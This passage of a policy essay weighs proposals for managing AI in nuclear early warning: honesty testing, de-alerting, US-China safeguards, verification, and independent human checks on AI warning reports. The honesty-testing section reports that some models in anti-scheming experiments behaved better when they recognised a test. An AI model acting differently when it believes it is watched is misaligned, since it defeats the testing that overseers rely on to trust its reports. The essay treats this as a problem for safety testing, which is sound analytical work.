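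Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk, or may find that the lowest achievable figure is still too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile anyway because it would show how little a pledge alone guarantees. Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, looks more practical because it requires only comparing the same system with and without AI.

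### Testing models for honesty

The Federation of American Scientists also proposes a dedicated testing program for AI in nuclear-related systems, covering reliability and deliberate attempts to make the AI fail. The proposal does not single out honesty, but the program could easily include tests for it. Testers could cut a radar feed and check whether the system reports the loss, or plant a document that contradicts the others and check whether the summary leaves it out. They could then ask the system whether a second sensor had confirmed the launch.

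Such tests would need to be repeated thousands of times, and they are cheap enough for that. If a model passes all *n* independent trials, there is 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate under 1 in 1,000 takes some 3,000 trials without a failure. This result also assumes that a real attack looks like the trials and that the model behaves no better when it recognises a test. Some models in the anti-scheming experiments did behave better when they recognised one. Honesty tests are therefore much more reliable for ruling out bad models than for certifying good ones.

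Somebody also has to write realistic tests, but participants in the roundtable complained that policymakers often don't understand the models and developers often don't understand nuclear operations. A separate Federation of American Scientists paper, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, lists automation bias, hallucinations and exploitable software among the hazards that the US government would have to manage.

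### More time to decide

Gryazin wants measures that restore time for nuclear decisions, including de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of weapons so that nobody can fire them within minutes. The Arms Control Association also favours moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. Lin observes that a state without vulnerable silo missiles would not need to launch on warning, though he takes no position on scrapping them. One panellist at the roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time.

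Waiting half an hour, until the first warheads are due, is the only one of these proposals that could give a president direct evidence. The president would then know whether the warheads were real, whatever had caused the report.

One objection is that if the attack is real, silo missiles and the people and networks needed to order retaliation might not survive it. Another is that in a crisis, two states that had lowered their alert levels might race to raise them again, and each would see the other preparing. Britain says its patrolling submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire, but Britain has no silo missiles to lose, and the change would be much larger for the United States.

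Extra time also has to bring new evidence, which it did not do for the years-old error in the Minab target file.

### The American and Chinese proposals of September 2026

Two participants in a long-running expert dialogue published proposals shortly before the September summit between Trump and Xi. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on AI attacking those systems autonomously, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

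Both rules on cyberattacks would reduce the danger that a malfunctioning AI tampers with a warning system and starts a crisis. But neither, as reported, would stop a person from ordering the same attack, which would leave an officer looking at the same falsified data.

A shared definition could do more if it required some evidence from outside the AI system, but the report mentions no such requirement. Agreement may also come slowly. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the two teams had earlier identified the need for a common glossary. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds of talks since 2019 and three reports on terminology. In that collection, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and suggests that the two countries instead break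 nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identify the risks at each one. That would at least force them to discuss the steps that inform a decision.

A hotline gives a leader a source of information that doesn't depend on the leader's own computers. But a government that had launched an attack would deny it too, so a bare denial proves little. A call would be more useful if it gave details that officers could check, such as the range where a test missile should land.

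A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023, and that Beijing can take days to respond. Neither government had publicly endorsed the experts' proposals when they appeared. After the summit, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported on 25 September. Freeman's objection applies to this channel too until someone has used it in a crisis.

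### Whether one state could check another

Lin thinks agreements limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". States can count silos and submarines by satellite, but they can't inspect software that way. On-site inspectors would do little better, because they would have to examine the code actually running on a computer, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. Saltini and Pan agree there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control, though they hope states might agree on measurable goals.

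Lin is probably right about limits on AI, but the problem is less severe for measures that let a human check a report. A state that secretly abandons its independent warning channel mainly makes its own leader easier to fool, whereas secretly keeping extra missiles would give it an advantage over its rival. Each side therefore has a reason to keep a promise to maintain such a channel, even when nobody is monitoring it. Lin advises states to manage the risks of their own AI through self-restraint.

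That reason can fail. Saltini and Pan warn that a state which feels weaker may accept more risk to decide faster, and its rival would share the consequences of a mistaken launch. Outsiders could still see some evidence. Governments could exchange their methods for testing models without revealing the results, hold joint exercises with invented data, and make regular test calls on the hotline. Changes in alert posture are easier to observe than software, especially the removal of missiles from silos. Full transparency would be unwise, because revealing exactly how a state's second channel works would show an attacker how to defeat it.

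### The case that AI makes warning safer

In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp recalled their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In early warning, AI could reduce false alarms and make detection faster and clearer, which would leave leaders more time. Shaw, Williams and colleagues, in a 2025 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also list greater confidence in warnings among the benefits of new commercial technology.

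The gain from AI could be large, and it would be foolish to give it up. In the worked example with invented numbers, one satellite alarm meant a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. If AI cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 without missing more attacks, that chance would rise to about 50 per cent. A well-informed officer who rejected nine in ten false alarms would add the same amount.

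As a counterexample, Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have declared the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains everything a real attack would produce. His argument is only partly convincing. The tape would have fooled an AI that read only NORAD's processed data, but one with its own connections to the sensors could have noticed that they showed no launches. The example therefore supports giving an AI separate connections to the sensors more than it counts against using AI.

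Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, makes a different case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). A president under attack now chooses from a limited set of prepared options. Ford argues that AI could adapt them within minutes, perhaps sparing some targets, and estimate the civilian harm. He rightly insists on comparing AI with the present system, in which the president will never have hours to decide or many advisers to consult. But his tool would improve the choice of response without checking whether an attack is under way, so it would work just as smoothly if there were none.

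So the arguments for AI in warning and for an independent check are compatible. AI could do most of the sorting, while a smaller conventional channel confirmed the few reports that might lead to a launch. This would preserve the benefit Scharre and Depp see, though the second channel would add cost.

### The case that AI is a minor cause of nuclear risk

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) thinks researchers have spent too much effort on machines that launch missiles. He argues that politics and war will always decide nuclear use, and that no leader would surrender the most important decision of a lifetime or blindly follow an AI's advice. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He would rather regulate hypersonic glide weapons, which he says can cut decision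 time from 15–30 minutes to under 10.

Singer is persuasive about delegation. But his argument doesn't cover the harder case raised in a reader's comment on the article, in which a leader consults a brilliant AI as one of many advisers. Nor does it cover a leader who has never heard of the AI that wrote part of the briefing. Singer counts misperception among the real dangers and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images, so he is closer to the people who worry about false reports than his title suggests.

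His preferred reform, limiting glide weapons, would also help with verification because it would help preserve radar as a second sensor. Glide weapons still take off on rockets with a hot plume, so infrared satellites should detect the launch as early as before, but radars have less time to confirm it.

Ford also sees more danger outside nuclear command. An AI that picks targets efficiently in a conventional war might recommend striking command posts that also control nuclear weapons, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. None of the measures for checking warnings would prevent that strike, though they might help the other side interpret it correctly.

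Even if politics and war matter most, false reports do not become unimportant, because a false alarm is far more convincing in wartime.

### Old systems and short minutes

Keeping AI out of warning systems would not make them safe. The chip that failed in 1980 was simple and conventional, and old equipment tends to become harder to repair as parts and specialists disappear. Saltini and Pan rightly hold states responsible for preventing accidents whether they use floppy disks or the newest AI. But engineers could build a channel without AI using new computers and conventional code simple enough to inspect line by line. Its advantage would be that it doesn't share the AI's faults.

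The most difficult objection is that a president has about seven minutes to decide, spends many of them listening to a briefing, and has no time to inspect anything. More detail on a screen could make the decision worse.

Most of the checking would have to happen earlier, among officers who watch missile launches every day. They could apply a rule written in peacetime, such as never reporting high confidence in an attack until a sensor outside the AI system has confirmed it. The president would then need to know only whether that confirmation exists. Waiting for radar confirmation would use up part of the time for deliberation. If an intruder had falsified both the AI system's report and the outside confirmation, no display would reveal it in the minutes left. The president's remaining protection would be forces that could survive an attack, because they would make it possible to wait.
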